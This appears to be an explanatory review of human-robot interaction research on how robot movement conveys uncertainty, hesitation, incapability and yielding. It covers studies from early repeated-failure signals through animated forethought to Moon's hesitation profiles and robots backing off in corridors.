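# How Robots Express Uncertainty, Hesitation and Incapability Through Motion

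## What people read from a robot's movement

People who watch a robot move infer what it is trying to do, how sure it is and whether it is capable of the task. Some research in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with one another, looks at how to shape these inferences through movement, without words or warning lights. Part of that work examines how motion can show that a robot is unsure, hesitating or unable to finish a task. This matters because someone who shares a room with a robot has to decide whether to help, wait, step aside or take the controls.

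*Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ways a robot arm can carry a cup from a table towards a person. The arm can move smoothly, or it can pass through the same positions but stop partway and restart. Someone watching the second motion may conclude that the arm is less capable, that its cup is heavier, or that it does not know what to do. The paper's experiments confirmed that a pause makes an arm look less confident and less competent.

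Roboticists split such a movement into its *path*, the sequence of positions the robot moves through, and its *timing*, when it reaches each one. Together these form a *trajectory*. The *end-effector* is the hand, gripper or tool at the end of the arm, here the gripper that holds the cup. Planning software for robot arms mostly works on the path and leaves the timing to the controller, the lower-level software that drives the joints. As a result, much of what the watcher reads into the movement comes from timing that nobody chose.

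Four more terms need defining because their everyday meanings overlap. *Uncertainty* is the robot's lack of knowledge about the world, the right action or its chance of success. *Confidence* is how sure the robot is (actual confidence) or looks (perceived confidence). *Competence* is how capable the robot is, or looks, at the task. A robot that moves slowly and carefully may look as unsure as one that fumbles, but only the fumbling robot looks inept. *Hesitation* is movement in which the robot pauses, slows, retreats or restarts before committing to an action, whatever the cause.

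### One pause, four causes

A bystander usually needs to know why a robot has stopped. It may lack a piece of information, in which case it needs an answer or a cleared path. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in a public urban space, passersby could look through a peephole and read what the robot was uncertain about. They stepped in to help 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the explanation first and adapted their help to it.

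A robot may also know exactly what to do but be unable to do it. This inability to complete a task is called *incapability*. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) gives the example of a cup too heavy for the robot's arm to lift. Instructions wouldn't help the robot in this case, so a person would have to empty the cup or lift it.

A robot arm that draws back because a person is reaching for the same object may be working perfectly. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers, points out that people hesitate to negotiate right of way as well as to show that they are unsure. When the arm is giving way, the helpful response is to take the object, because stopping to offer assistance prolongs the delay.

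Finally, the robot may have a fault. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes one called paralysis. The planner scores two routes almost equally, and committing to either adds a small penalty, so standing still for one more step scores slightly better. The planner then repeats the comparison and gets the same result. To an observer, the robot seems to be making up its mind. Waiting will not end the paralysis, so it is sensible to keep clear and fetch the operator.

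Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the same point about ambiguity in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, writing that hesitation "may reflect caution, yielding, replanning, or failure". This ambiguity causes trouble outside the laboratory. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. All four people stop too, and the robot could be either letting them pass or stuck. After a few seconds they walk around it, but just then it sets off again, into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run. The robot had not been giving way, but she could not have known that from its movement.

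Repeating a failed action does not necessarily make the cause clear. When Kwon and colleagues had a simulated robot repeat a failing action three times, the 60 people who saw that version gave the true cause an average rank of 3.02, where 1 was best. The other explanations included a mechanical or software breakdown, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. Designers have seldom tried to separate such causes. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), most methods for communicating a robot's uncertainty reduce it to a yes-or-no condition, a single probability, an impending failure or one gesture suited to one situation.

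### Working backwards from the movement

People infer each other's confidence from hand movements alone. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) filmed two people doing a hard visual task, deciding which of two briefly shown images contained an odd patch. The two answered by moving a marble into one of two holes, then rated their own confidence from 1 to 6. Observers watched 390 clips of the hand movements and guessed the ratings. Every clip began 300 milliseconds before the hand moved, so observers couldn't tell how long the decision had taken. They guessed lower confidence for slower movements, an effect that was significant for 12 of the 13 observers in the analysis, and their guesses tracked the two people's own ratings. Observers also seemed to use their own speed as a reference, since those who moved more slowly than the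 filmed people tended to rate them as more confident than they rated themselves. A follow-up with 69 people, *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* (2015), again found that faster movements look more confident.

People can read doubt from slow hand movements because unsure people move more slowly. A robot's speed isn't linked to its uncertainty unless someone builds in that link. If an arm slows down because of a speed limit in its controller, the watcher will still see doubt.

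The reasoning runs from effect to cause. The watcher cannot see the robot's internal state, and so asks which state would make this movement likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses it like this:

P(state | movement) = P(movement | state) × P(state) / P(movement)

The left-hand side is how strongly to believe in a state after seeing the movement. P(movement | state), the likelihood, is how probable the movement would be if the robot were in that state. P(state), the prior, is how plausible the state was beforehand. P(movement) is the probability of the movement across all the states, and dividing by it makes the final beliefs add up to one. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats people's guesses about a robot's goals and objectives this way, and extends the idea to the robot's confidence.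 An *observer model* is a mathematical account of what a person watching a movement will infer from it. It requires only that people's judgements shift roughly as the formula predicts, not that they do the arithmetic.

A stop alone can suggest that a robot isn't working normally without indicating why. For example, suppose a watcher gives an arm an 80% chance of working normally, an 8% chance of not knowing something, and a 4% chance each of being unable to do the task, giving way and malfunctioning. Suppose a normally working arm stops in mid-carry 5% of the time, and an arm in any of the other states does so 60% of the time. After one stop, the probability that the arm is working normally falls from 80% to 25%. The probability of not knowing rises to 30%, and the other three rise to 15% each. Not knowing is still twice as likely as each of those three, as it was before the stop. To tell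 these four states apart, the watcher needs to see a movement that is more likely in one of them than in the others.

Context also affects how people read a robot's movement. If a person's hand is moving towards the same cup, giving way becomes a more plausible explanation before the arm has done anything. People's expectations also depend on what they believe about machines. In seven experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person or an artificial agent make a series of choices, most often about which of two noisy images contained a striped patch, and rated how confident the agent was. The same process generated both agents' behaviour. Participants took accuracy and response time into account, but still rated the artificial agent as more confident than the human for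 identical behaviour. The last experiment manipulated beliefs about the agents' ability and found that those beliefs explained the difference. Two of the experiments called the artificial agent a robot, though participants saw only a picture of one beside its choices. It is reasonable to guess that people would also overestimate the confidence of a physical arm relative to a person's, but these experiments did not test that.

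### Why silence misleads

People interpret a robot's behavior even when it gives no deliberate signal, and they fill the gaps with what they already expect. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, describe robots that stay motionless while they compute a movement and then suddenly act. Staying still makes them look idle. Even robotics researchers have mistaken a planning robot for an idle one, and its arm has narrowly missed them when it moved.

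When people don't know what a robot can do, they often guess wrong. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a survey of 9,341 adults in six countries. Those who watched demonstration videos without an explanatory label correctly judged the range of tasks a robot could do only 27.9% of the time, and overestimated it 35.0% of the time. The videos of real robots all came from a single institute, so the exact figures may not hold for other videos.

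In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) studied what influences people's beliefs about what a robot can do. They call this perceived capability and distinguish it from true capability, which is what the robot can actually do. They measured perceived capability by asking viewers to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the robot could manage each of fourteen jobs, such as doing laundry or taking out the trash.

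In their first study, Cha and colleagues showed viewers a robot fetching a meal from a microwave in 2.3 minutes and in 1.15 minutes. Doubling the speed would be a large engineering advance, but it raised the average rating only from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not statistically significant. Viewers noticed the extra speed, but some said it had no bearing on whether the robot could do other jobs. The researchers call this under-perception. They kept 14 of the 20 people they recruited, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Their earlier study, *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance* (2013), found a small advantage for a more capable robot, and viewers mentioned that robot's speed and lack of pauses.

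The second study, with 186 people, added speech. The robot either fetched the meal or dropped it, and it either kept quiet, warned a nearby actor of its movements ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted about basketball, or did both. Each person saw two of the eight videos. Dropping the meal cut the rating of physical capability from 5.30 to 4.04. Speech raised the rating from 4.35 to 4.74, which is over-perception, because talking doesn't improve a robot's grip. When the robot succeeded, it scored higher if it chatted (5.59) than if it gave warnings (5.18), but when it failed, it scored higher if it gave warnings (4.14) than if it chatted (3.93). Viewers remarked that the warnings "revealed its limitations", and the drop surprised them less.

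The silent robot was rated lower than the robots that spoke, so silence does not always improve people's opinion of a robot. Its rating reflects the expectations viewers already had, which may be too high or too low. Cha and colleagues measured first impressions of videos, and none of their viewers had to depend on the robot.

### Relying too much and too little

Misjudging what a robot can do starts to have consequences when people depend on it. *Over-reliance* is depending on a robot for more than it can do. *Under-reliance* is avoiding or overriding a robot that could have done the job. *Trust calibration* means matching a person's trust to what the robot can do, which may require lowering trust as well as raising it. A *takeover* is a person's decision to stop relying on the robot and either control it or do the task themselves. Brown and colleagues filmed a justified takeover in which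 a cleaning robot became stuck among passengers leaving a plane and a supervisor drove it away by hand.

As an example of over-reliance, Nakajima cites the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, where the safety driver relied too heavily on an automated system that failed to brake for a pedestrian. Under-reliance rarely hurts anyone so directly, but Pagliarani and colleagues argue that it sustains itself, because people who expect little of a robot seldom use it and never find out what it can do.

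People need more than the right average level of trust in a robot. Pagliarani and colleagues take two further requirements from Lee and See's work on trust in automation. *Resolution* means that trust varies with ability, so people trust a robot that grasps successfully 90% of the time more than one that succeeds 60% of the time. *Specificity* means that trust depends on the particular function and moment, since a robot that grasps well may still be bad at handing things over. Movement is a promising way to support specificity in particular, because an arm can hesitate over one grasp and not over the next.

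It is hard to tell from questionnaires whether people then behave differently. Pagliarani and colleagues point to an experiment in which participants carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. Pagliarani's team recommends recording what people do, such as how often they intervene or override the robot, as well as what they say.

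A claim that expressive motion "works" can therefore mean three different things, and the evidence for each has to come from a different kind of test:

- *Do people recognise the signal?* Viewers can watch a movement and report what they think it means.
- *Is the signal true of the robot?* An arm that paused at random might look convincingly unsure, and its pauses would be worthless as information. Testing this means comparing the movement with the robot's actual knowledge or ability.
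- *Do people act better because of it?* Someone has to have a decision to make, such as whether to help or take over, and the signal has to improve it.

Patel and colleagues' observers recognised confidence in the movement of a human hand, and their judgements were largely accurate. The observers did not have to make a decision, however, so the last question remains open.

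## Early signals of being stuck or having failed, 2001–2011

In two early approaches, a robot could ask for help through movement, without a face, screen or voice. It either repeated the action that was failing or moved back and forth where it was stuck. Both movements were simple enough for a robot to perform automatically wherever it got into trouble. In a third approach, from 2011, a professional animator created the movements. The animator could express much more but had to work on one task at a time.

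### Repeating the failed action

In *Learning and interacting in human-robot domains*, Nicolescu and Mataric (2001) worked with a mobile robot that had a person as both teacher and collaborator. The person demonstrated a task, and the robot built a high-level description of it from things it could already do. Nicolescu's doctoral thesis on the same line of work, *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration, Generalization and Practice in Human-Robot Domains* (2003), used a Pioneer 2DX, a wheeled research robot. The robot learned to visit targets in order, drive a slalom and carry objects through gates. Each step of a learned task had a condition that marked it as achieved.

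Nicolescu and Mataric then extended the system to cope with surprises during a task. Nicolescu's project page at the University of Nevada, Reno lists two demonstrations in which the robot's actions communicated its intentions. In one it had to pick up an object it could not get at, and in the other it had to drive through a blocked gate. The strategy at the gate runs like this:

1. The robot tries to drive through and fails.
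2. It tries the same action again.
3. A person sees the attempt, sees what is stopping it, and clears the gate.
4. The robot drives through and carries on with the task.

According to Nicolescu and Mataric, the robot could get a person's help in this way without any explicit communication. A successful demonstration shows that someone can recognize that the robot needs help and respond, but finding out how often passersby would do so requires counting those who helped and those who didn't.

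Repetition is an honest signal, because the robot shows the action it cannot complete. How informative it is depends on how much of the problem an onlooker can see. At a blocked gate, an onlooker can see both where the robot is heading and what is in the way. In Kwon and colleagues' example of a cup too heavy to lift, the arm would reach, grasp, rewind and repeat, but an onlooker cannot see the cup's weight. The arm also never gets as far as lifting, so an onlooker could suppose that it was meant to turn the cup, slide it or just hold it. Kwon's team points out that robots sometimes fail before they start, which leaves both the goal and the cause unclear.

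Another problem is that a second attempt looks like an ordinary retry. People often retry things and succeed, so a considerate onlooker might let the robot keep trying. Further failures make success look less likely, but each one takes time.

### Back and forth in front of a paper cup

Kobayashi and Yamada started from the problem of a sweeping robot that meets a chair on floor it is supposed to clean. The robot can steer around the chair and leave that patch dirty, push the chair aside after judging whether it may touch it, or get a person to move it. It could ask aloud, but a robot that cannot recognise the obstacle has to repeat the same general sentence every time, and they expected this to irritate people.

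*Interaction Design for Noticing Robot's Function* (Kobayashi and Yamada, 2005) explores ways to let people discover what a robot can do by noticing how its actions relate to their own. *Making a Mobile Robot to Express its Mind by Motion Overlap* (Kobayashi and Yamada, 2009) gives a fuller account. *Motion overlap* means programming a robot with a movement that people make in the same predicament, so that onlookers interpret it as they would interpret a person. Kobayashi and Yamada had the robot move briefly backwards and forwards, modelled on someone carrying baggage who hesitates in front of a closed door. They preferred this to turning left and right because it keeps the robot on course and would also suit a robot arm.

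They tested the movement with a Khepera II, a miniature wheeled robot, in a walled tabletop arena of 40 by 30 centimetres with two white paper cups as obstacles. When the robot's sensors detected something ahead, it stopped, gave a signal, turned away and drove on. In one version the signal was the movement, 10 millimetres back and 10 millimetres forward. In the others it was a blinking red light or a buzzer, with the same on-off rhythm. The robot did not sweep, so participants had to imagine the sweeping. The experimenters told participants they could move anything and should help the robot if it needed help, but did not explain the signals.

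The 17 participants, none of whom had dealt with robots before, each saw all three signals in random order. Nine moved a cup after the motion, five after the buzzer and four after the light. The eight who did not respond to the motion never moved a cup. The overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the evidence that the motion worked better than each of the other signals is weaker. Only five people moved a cup after the motion but not after the light, and only four after the motion but not after the buzzer. Kobayashi and Yamada accepted both differences at a lenient 10% level, using an approximate test. An exact test on the same counts gives p-values of about 0.06 for the light and 0.13 for the buzzer.

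Their results for each participant also make it possible to sort the helpers by when they saw each signal:

| Signal | Seen first | Seen second | Seen third | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-and-forth motion | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 17 |
| Buzzer | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 17 |
| Light | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 17 |

None of the five people who saw the motion first helped the robot, either then or in their later trials. Five unresponsive people may have been given the same order by chance, or the motion may only make sense to someone who has already seen the robot blink or beep and started to wonder what it needs. Kobayashi and Yamada suspected an effect of the combination and left it for further study. The question matters in practice because someone meeting such a robot at home for the first time won't have seen it blink or beep either.

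Kobayashi and Yamada explain the motion's advantage with an idea from Desmond Morris's writing on human behaviour. An *intention movement* is the start of an action that a person hasn't yet carried out, such as gripping the arms of a chair when they want to leave a conversation. The robot's shuttling resembles this because it repeatedly starts forward and stops. The movement points to the obstacle, whereas a light or a buzzer has no connection with what the robot was just doing.

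The Khepera made the same movement at walls as at cups, so the movement did not show whether anyone could do something about the obstacle. The robot met a wall first in every trial, so participants first saw each signal in front of something they could not remove, and had to work out that a cup was different. The signal correctly showed that something blocked the robot's way, but it was weaker evidence that the robot needed help, because the robot then turned and carried on whether or not anyone helped. If a home robot shuffled at every skirting board, people would soon learn to ignore the signal.

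Participants' questionnaire answers did not match their actions. When explaining why they had moved a cup, participants cited the buzzer more often than the motion, although fewer had moved one after hearing the buzzer than after seeing the motion. Kobayashi and Yamada did not treat the questionnaire as conclusive, because people who treat a machine socially often give other reasons for what they did.

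### An animator's robot

Film animators have long had to make drawn objects look as if they think. Two of their standard techniques are *anticipation*, which prepares the audience for an action, and *follow-through*, which brings the action to a believable end. John Lasseter of Pixar gave the example of a character about to snatch cheese from a mousetrap, who looks at the cheese well before reaching for it because such a big decision takes time.

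Takayama and colleagues applied these techniques to the problem of robots that stand still while planning and then suddenly move. Dooley, a character animator at Pixar, animated a computer model of the PR2, a wheeled robot with arms. The robot opened a door, delivered a drink, ushered a person into a room, or asked someone to plug it into a socket. The animation added two kinds of expression to these tasks:

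- *Forethought* came just before the action. The robot looked in the direction it was about to turn, for example, or looked around the door handle and scratched its head.
- *Reaction* came after the outcome. The robot rolled away at a lively pace after a success and slumped off slowly after a failure.

Both also used smaller cues. The robot edged forwards or backwards to show engagement with a person or object, and raised its torso slightly to show confidence or lowered it to show doubt. The versions without expression followed the behaviour of the real PR2 as closely as possible.

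The researchers recruited 273 adults through local mailing lists and Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw the robot show both forethought and reaction, one saw only forethought, one saw only reaction, and one saw neither. Everyone watched four clips of the robot about to act and then four clips of the outcomes, two successes and two failures. After each clip, viewers said what the robot was trying to do and how sure they were. They also rated the robot from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including appeal, competence and confidence.

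Forethought made viewers surer of their interpretations, with an average of 5.69 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale, but not measurably more accurate. This is a concern because being more certain of a wrong guess doesn't make someone near a robot arm any safer. The test of accuracy was crude, though. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of two chosen verbs, which for the drink were "serve" and "deliver", so a viewer who wrote that the robot was handing someone a drink would have scored zero. The task affected accuracy far more than forethought did, with 84% of descriptions matching for the door and only 29% for ushering. Takayama's team suggests that the clear staging made the answer obvious, since a scene containing just a robot, a person and a door leaves little to guess.

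Viewers also found the robot with forethought more appealing (4.83 against 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54). They did not rate it significantly higher on competence, intelligence or confidence. According to the paper's design advice, forethought makes a robot seem surer of its next actions, but in the results the viewers became surer.

Reaction had a different effect, making the robot seem smarter. The researchers measured this by merging the closely correlated ratings of competence and intelligence into a single "smart" score. A robot that looked pleased or disappointed at the outcome scored 4.72, against 3.86 for one that did not react, and this difference held after allowing for whether the robot had succeeded. Success raised the score by nearly the same amount, from 3.86 to 4.74. Perceived confidence rose with success, from 3.96 to 4.68, but the detailed results show no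 such rise from reacting.

This is awkward for trust calibration, because a robot that slumps after failing to deliver a drink is no better at delivering drinks. It may still deserve some credit, since a robot that can tell it has failed is more useful than one that can't. In the clips, the animator knew the outcome and drew the reaction to match. A working robot would need software that detects failure, and its display of disappointment would be only as accurate as that detection. Takayama and colleagues propose that the program tracking the robot's goals should trigger the reaction.

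The study does not show whether a robot's reactions help people understand a failure. It reports how reactions affected viewers' impressions of the robot, but not whether viewers could tell what had gone wrong. The questionnaire also asked viewers what they would do next if they were the person in the clip, but the paper gives no results for that question. The real PR2 could not have copied the performance exactly, because the animation ignored some of the robot's physical limits, particularly the speed of its torso lift, which was the main cue for confidence.

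### A new performance for every task

An animator can show things that repetition and shuttling cannot. With the heavy cup, for example, the robot could look from the cup to the shelf where it belongs, strain upwards and then sag. But someone has to invent that sequence, and it will be of little use when the robot faces a stuck valve. Takayama's four tasks required twelve expressive performances, because each task needed one for forethought, one for success and one for failure. Kwon and colleagues identify this hand-crafting as the drawback of the approach.

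A sinking torso and a slow exit would suit a failure at almost any task, so an onlooker can learn from them only that something went badly. To identify the goal, an animator has to create new looks and gestures for each task, such as inspecting a door handle, and a robot that meets an unforeseen obstacle will not have them.

Animation later became a common tool in the field. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a systematic review of 27 articles, concludes that these techniques improve people's impressions of robots and their understanding of a robot's intentions and state. It also calls for trials with other types of robot and over longer periods. That year, Kwon and colleagues tested a method that computes a new motion for each task, using repeated failure as the baseline.

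## Hesitation when a person and a robot want the same object or space, 2011–2021

AJung Moon and colleagues at the University of British Columbia based their robot's movements on measurements of people, whereas Takayama's team had used an animator. Moon's group studied *resource conflicts*, in which a person and a robot try to use the same object or space at once. When two people reach for the same pen, they usually settle it without speaking. Their hands pause in mid-air, and one of them draws back. Moon wanted a robot arm to make that movement so that a co-worker could see it giving way.

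Industrial robots already have a response to such conflicts. In an interview for *The Cobot Experience* (2020), a series about robots that work beside people, Moon described the usual "emergency stop", in which the robot halts at once, often abruptly, when someone seems to be in its way. The stop prevents a collision but doesn't settle who goes next. Brown and colleagues, who filmed the airport cleaning robots, call the resulting confusion the halting problem.

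### Two men and a sponge

The work began with recordings of human hesitation. *Gesture, Gaze, Touch, and Hesitation* (Hart, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014), an overview of the laboratory's research, describes the setup. Two male undergraduates sat across a small table from each other, with a sponge in the middle. Each wore headphones and had motion sensors on his right arm. When a tone sounded, they had to reach out, touch the sponge and pull back. Sometimes both reached for it at the same time, and the sensors recorded how their arms moved next.

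In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) then had a robot arm with six joints copy the recorded reaches, both hesitant and ordinary. 86 survey participants watched recordings of the human and the robot and scored whether they saw hesitation. They recognised it in the robot arm too, so the trajectory alone can convey hesitation.

A copied recording is of little use for a reach of a different length or speed, so a robot needs a rule. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) extracted one from the recordings and called it the *Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile*. The profile is based on only two people, both men, so it may reflect how they hesitate as well as how people in general do.

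### The shape of a hesitation

The profile describes how strongly the hand accelerates and when. In an uninterrupted reach, acceleration peaks soon after the hand starts moving, and an equally strong braking peak follows near the end. In a hesitation, the braking comes much sooner and is stronger than the initial acceleration. A small forward peak follows as the braking eases and the hand almost stops, and then the hand returns to where it started.

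Let a₁ be the acceleration at the launch peak and t₁ the time the hand takes to get there. As programmed for a robot arm, the profile sets the rest by fixed ratios:

- The braking peak is a₂ = −1.24 × a₁, and it comes 0.89 × t₁ after the launch peak.
- The small forward peak is a₃ = 0.16 × a₁, and it comes 0.96 × t₁ after the braking peak.

Because these are ratios, the same profile fits a short quick reach and a long slow one. Take a reach of 40 centimetres with a planned duration of three seconds:

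| Moment | Time from start | Acceleration | Distance covered | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch peak | 0.63 s | 0.257 m/s² | 2.7 cm | 11.1 cm/s |
| Braking peak | 1.20 s | −0.318 m/s² | 10.3 cm | 9.4 cm/s |
| Small forward peak | 1.81 s | 0.041 m/s² | 12.1 cm | 0.9 cm/s |

Without a conflict, the arm would brake hardest 2.37 seconds into this reach, and no harder than it accelerated at the start. The hesitating arm brakes more than a second earlier and gets only about 30% of the way to the object.

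A robot can work all this out while it is running, in four steps:

1. It plans the ordinary reach as a smooth curve, which fixes a₁ and t₁.
2. It multiplies these by the ratios to get the size and timing of the other two peaks.
3. It calculates two further pieces of curve, one from the launch peak to the braking peak and one from there to the small forward peak. Each piece takes over the position, speed and acceleration with which the last one ended, so the arm doesn't jolt.
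4. If a sensor reports a conflict, the arm leaves the planned reach at the launch peak, follows the two pieces and returns to its starting point.

The height of the hand depends only on how far forward it is, so the arm stays on its planned path and only its timing expresses hesitation. The robot must also detect the conflict before the launch peak, which comes about a fifth of the way through the planned time. If a person reaches for the object after that, the robot needs a different response.

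For comparison, Moon programmed a typical industrial way of avoiding a collision. The arm's speed changed at a steady rate rather than following a human curve. When it detected a conflict, the arm stopped abruptly, stayed still for a while and then went back. Both versions avoid the collision and leave the object to the person, but they differ in how the arm slows down and how long it pauses.

### Recognised, but no more useful than a stop

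The first of the three studies in Moon's thesis consisted of a pilot experiment and six online surveys on whether people see hesitation when a robot copies a human movement. The other two tested the profile.

For the second study, the researchers filmed a person and a six-jointed arm reaching for the same place. When their reaches clashed, the arm carried on into a collision, avoided it as an industrial robot would, or hesitated according to the profile. The 58 people who answered a survey about the videos recognised the profile-based motion as hesitating and yielding, and found it more human-like than the industrial version.

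In the third study, 24 participants worked quickly beside a larger arm with seven joints, and person and robot each reached into a shared container of parts in their own time. When they occasionally reached at the same time, the robot gave one of the same three responses. Participants again read the profile as hesitation, even though they were busy with a task. But compared with abrupt avoidance, hesitation did not significantly improve or worsen how well the pair worked or what people thought of the robot. Moon and colleagues also published the design and its effects in a 2013 journal article.

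The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since it had only 24 participants and clashes were occasional. There is also reason to expect little difference, because the person got the part and the robot went back with nothing whether the arm stopped abruptly or hesitated gracefully. Knowing that the arm is yielding might let someone carry on a fraction of a second sooner, but a person who is already reaching may well carry on anyway.

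People therefore recognize the profile well, but there is no evidence that it led them to act better. Whether it represents the robot accurately depends on how people interpret it. An arm that always withdraws after hesitating accurately signals that it will give way, but anyone who thinks the arm is undecided is mistaken, because its program had already determined what it would do before the hand slowed down.

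### Letting the person answer

Hart and colleagues point out that hesitation between people is mutual. Each person watches the other and adjusts, and a short exchange of gestures settles who goes first. A robot arm that makes a fixed hesitation motion and then returns to its home position takes no part in such an exchange, because nothing the person does can change the outcome.

In a more persistent variant of the profile, the arm stays close to where it stopped instead of going straight back, and repeats the same pattern of acceleration at 16% of the original strength. In the 40-centimetre example, one repeat moves the hand about 7 millimetres forward and 2 millimetres back in a little over a second. A programmer chooses how many repeats to allow. If the object becomes free in the meantime, the arm reaches for it again.

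Moon, in *Negotiating with robots*, a second thesis from 2017, developed this idea into the *Negotiative Hesitation Generator*. It is a program that computes the arm's trajectory in real time and keeps changing it in response to the person. Moon based it on the way people behave when neither gives way at once, which involves a lot of jerky motion as each decides whether to yield or grab. A conflict over the last part in a shared box could go like this:

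1. The person and the robot both reach for the part. The robot detects the other hand and brakes, but it stays near the box.
2. If the person keeps going, the robot yields and withdraws.
3. If the person pulls back, the robot tries again and takes the part.
4. If the person hesitates too, the robot edges forward, and the person can respond by taking the part or leaving it. How long this goes on depends on a setting for the robot's persistence.

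Moon tested the generator in experiments designed to produce frequent unplanned conflicts. Negotiation resolved conflicts faster and significantly improved the outcome of the shared task, without endangering participants. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) compared a negotiating robot with one that simply stopped, and the result again favoured negotiation. In the 2020 interview, Moon said that pairs finished their tasks much faster when the robot negotiated than when it always yielded.

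This design probably helped where the earlier one hadn't because it changed what the robot did as well as how it looked. In the 2012 comparison, the robot gave up the part either way. A robot that negotiates sometimes gets the part, which saves it a wasted trip. Conflicts were also more frequent in the later experiments, so any savings would add up faster.

This makes it hard to say how much the human-like movement contributed. Moon's comparison with plain stopping cannot separate the effect of that movement from the effect of the robot's rules about when to wait, retry and yield. A robot could follow the same rules while moving as abruptly as an industrial arm. If people negotiated less well with that robot, the hesitant movement would explain some of the benefit, and otherwise the rules would explain all of it.

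When Moon's group replaced one of two people with a very persistent robot, the remaining person tended to yield to it. Some of the time saved could therefore come from people deferring to the robot, which is good for the team's output but may not suit the worker. Moon raised a similar worry about pace, because people tend to match the speed of a robot beside them, and a slight increase in its speed could push them to work faster without noticing. The generator's persistence is adjustable, but as of 2020 Moon had not yet studied the effects of adjusting it.

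### Backing off without giving way

An experiment in Munich came closer to separating the gesture from the decision to stop or keep going. Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues, in *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion* (2017), asked 25 people to assemble sandwiches from cardboard ingredients while a robot arm "seasoned" them from empty bottles. When a collision became possible, the arm either stopped until the way was clear or kept going. In half the versions, it also made a *back-off* as soon as it detected the risk, moving backwards along its path for one second.

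| Robot's behaviour | Average trust (1–5) | Robot's time for its task |
|---|---|---|
| Backs off, then waits | 3.31 | 125 s |
| Waits, no back-off | 3.31 | 120 s |
| Backs off, then keeps going | 3.01 | 85 s |
| Keeps going, no back-off | 2.63 | 80 s |

Backing off made no difference to average trust when the robot waited. When the robot kept going, trust was somewhat higher with the back-off, but not significantly. The only significant difference in the table is between the robot that backed off and waited and the one that ignored the person. The four versions scored almost the same on predictability, from 3.17 to 3.25, so people did not find the robot easier to anticipate when it gave a cue.

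Waiting added roughly 40 seconds to the robot's task without helping the participants finish faster. They took about a minute in every version. When the robot stopped, 22 participants carried on with their own work and only 3 moved back to let it continue. Their opinions were divided. One was irritated when the robot waited, another was annoyed when it kept going, and a third wrote, "I found it best when the robot completely ignored me," because that made its next move easier to estimate.

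The version that backed off and then kept going is a useful test case for whether a signal is true. One participant liked it because the robot seemed to have taken the human into consideration. In a sense it had, since its sensors had detected a person and triggered the movement. But an intention movement is usually followed by the action it signals, and this retreat was not. A person who took it as permission to go ahead would have found the arm coming back at full speed.

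### Making way in a corridor

Wheeled robots run into conflicts over space at doorways and narrow passages. A robot that stops there to let someone through looks much like one that has stopped for any other reason. The Munich researchers therefore had their robot back up a little the way it had come, to show that the person could go first.

Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler (2021), in *Back-off*, first used videos to test a robot that backs off by reversing. The 167 people they interviewed at the university and in public places found the back-off easier to understand than three other ways of moving. The researchers then had 78 people meet a real robot at a bottleneck. The robot either stopped and waited, reversed 19 centimetres in one second, or reversed 54 centimetres in three seconds. Both reversals had the same top speed.

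The researchers report that the short back-off helped people get past more efficiently than stopping did in the second encounter. By the third, people lost only a little time whatever the robot did. The movement seems to have helped people learn what the robot would do, after which they no longer needed the help. This benefit is narrower than the videos might suggest, because a delivery robot on a pavement deals mostly with people who are meeting it for the first time, and most of them will not meet it again five minutes later.

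In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (2021), Reinhardt and Bengler asked 50 people in virtual reality how far and how fast a robot should reverse. The robot was a six-wheeled delivery robot scaled to five sizes, from 17.5 centimetres to 1.2 metres long. Participants first saw it back off at a door and heard what the movement meant. For each size, seen from the front and from the side, they then set the shortest reversing distance that would still convey this meaning and the speed they preferred.

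Larger robots needed to go further, but not in proportion. For a robot of length L metres, the average required distance was:

- seen from the side, 0.506 + 0.200 × L metres;
- seen from the front, 0.402 + 0.338 × L metres.

Doubling a robot's length from 0.5 to 1 metre raises the distance from 0.61 to 0.71 metres when people see it from the side, and from 0.57 to 0.74 metres when they see it from the front. These are averages, and participants differed a good deal. In the side view, the slope averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.36 between participants. If slopes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about three people in ten would want a larger robot to back off less.

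Participants chose distances averaging 0.64 metres, closer to the long back-off in the earlier experiment, which had been less efficient than the short one. The durations they chose averaged about one second, like the short back-off. Reinhardt and Bengler suggest that duration may matter more than distance for making the movement expressive. That would fit animators' emphasis on timing, but this experiment supports it only weakly. With the experiment's speed curve, the duration is twice the distance divided by the top speed. The controls started at a top speed of 1.4 metres per second, and participants on average stayed close to it. At that top speed, backing off 0.64 metres takes 0.9 seconds, so the starting value alone would have produced durations near one second.

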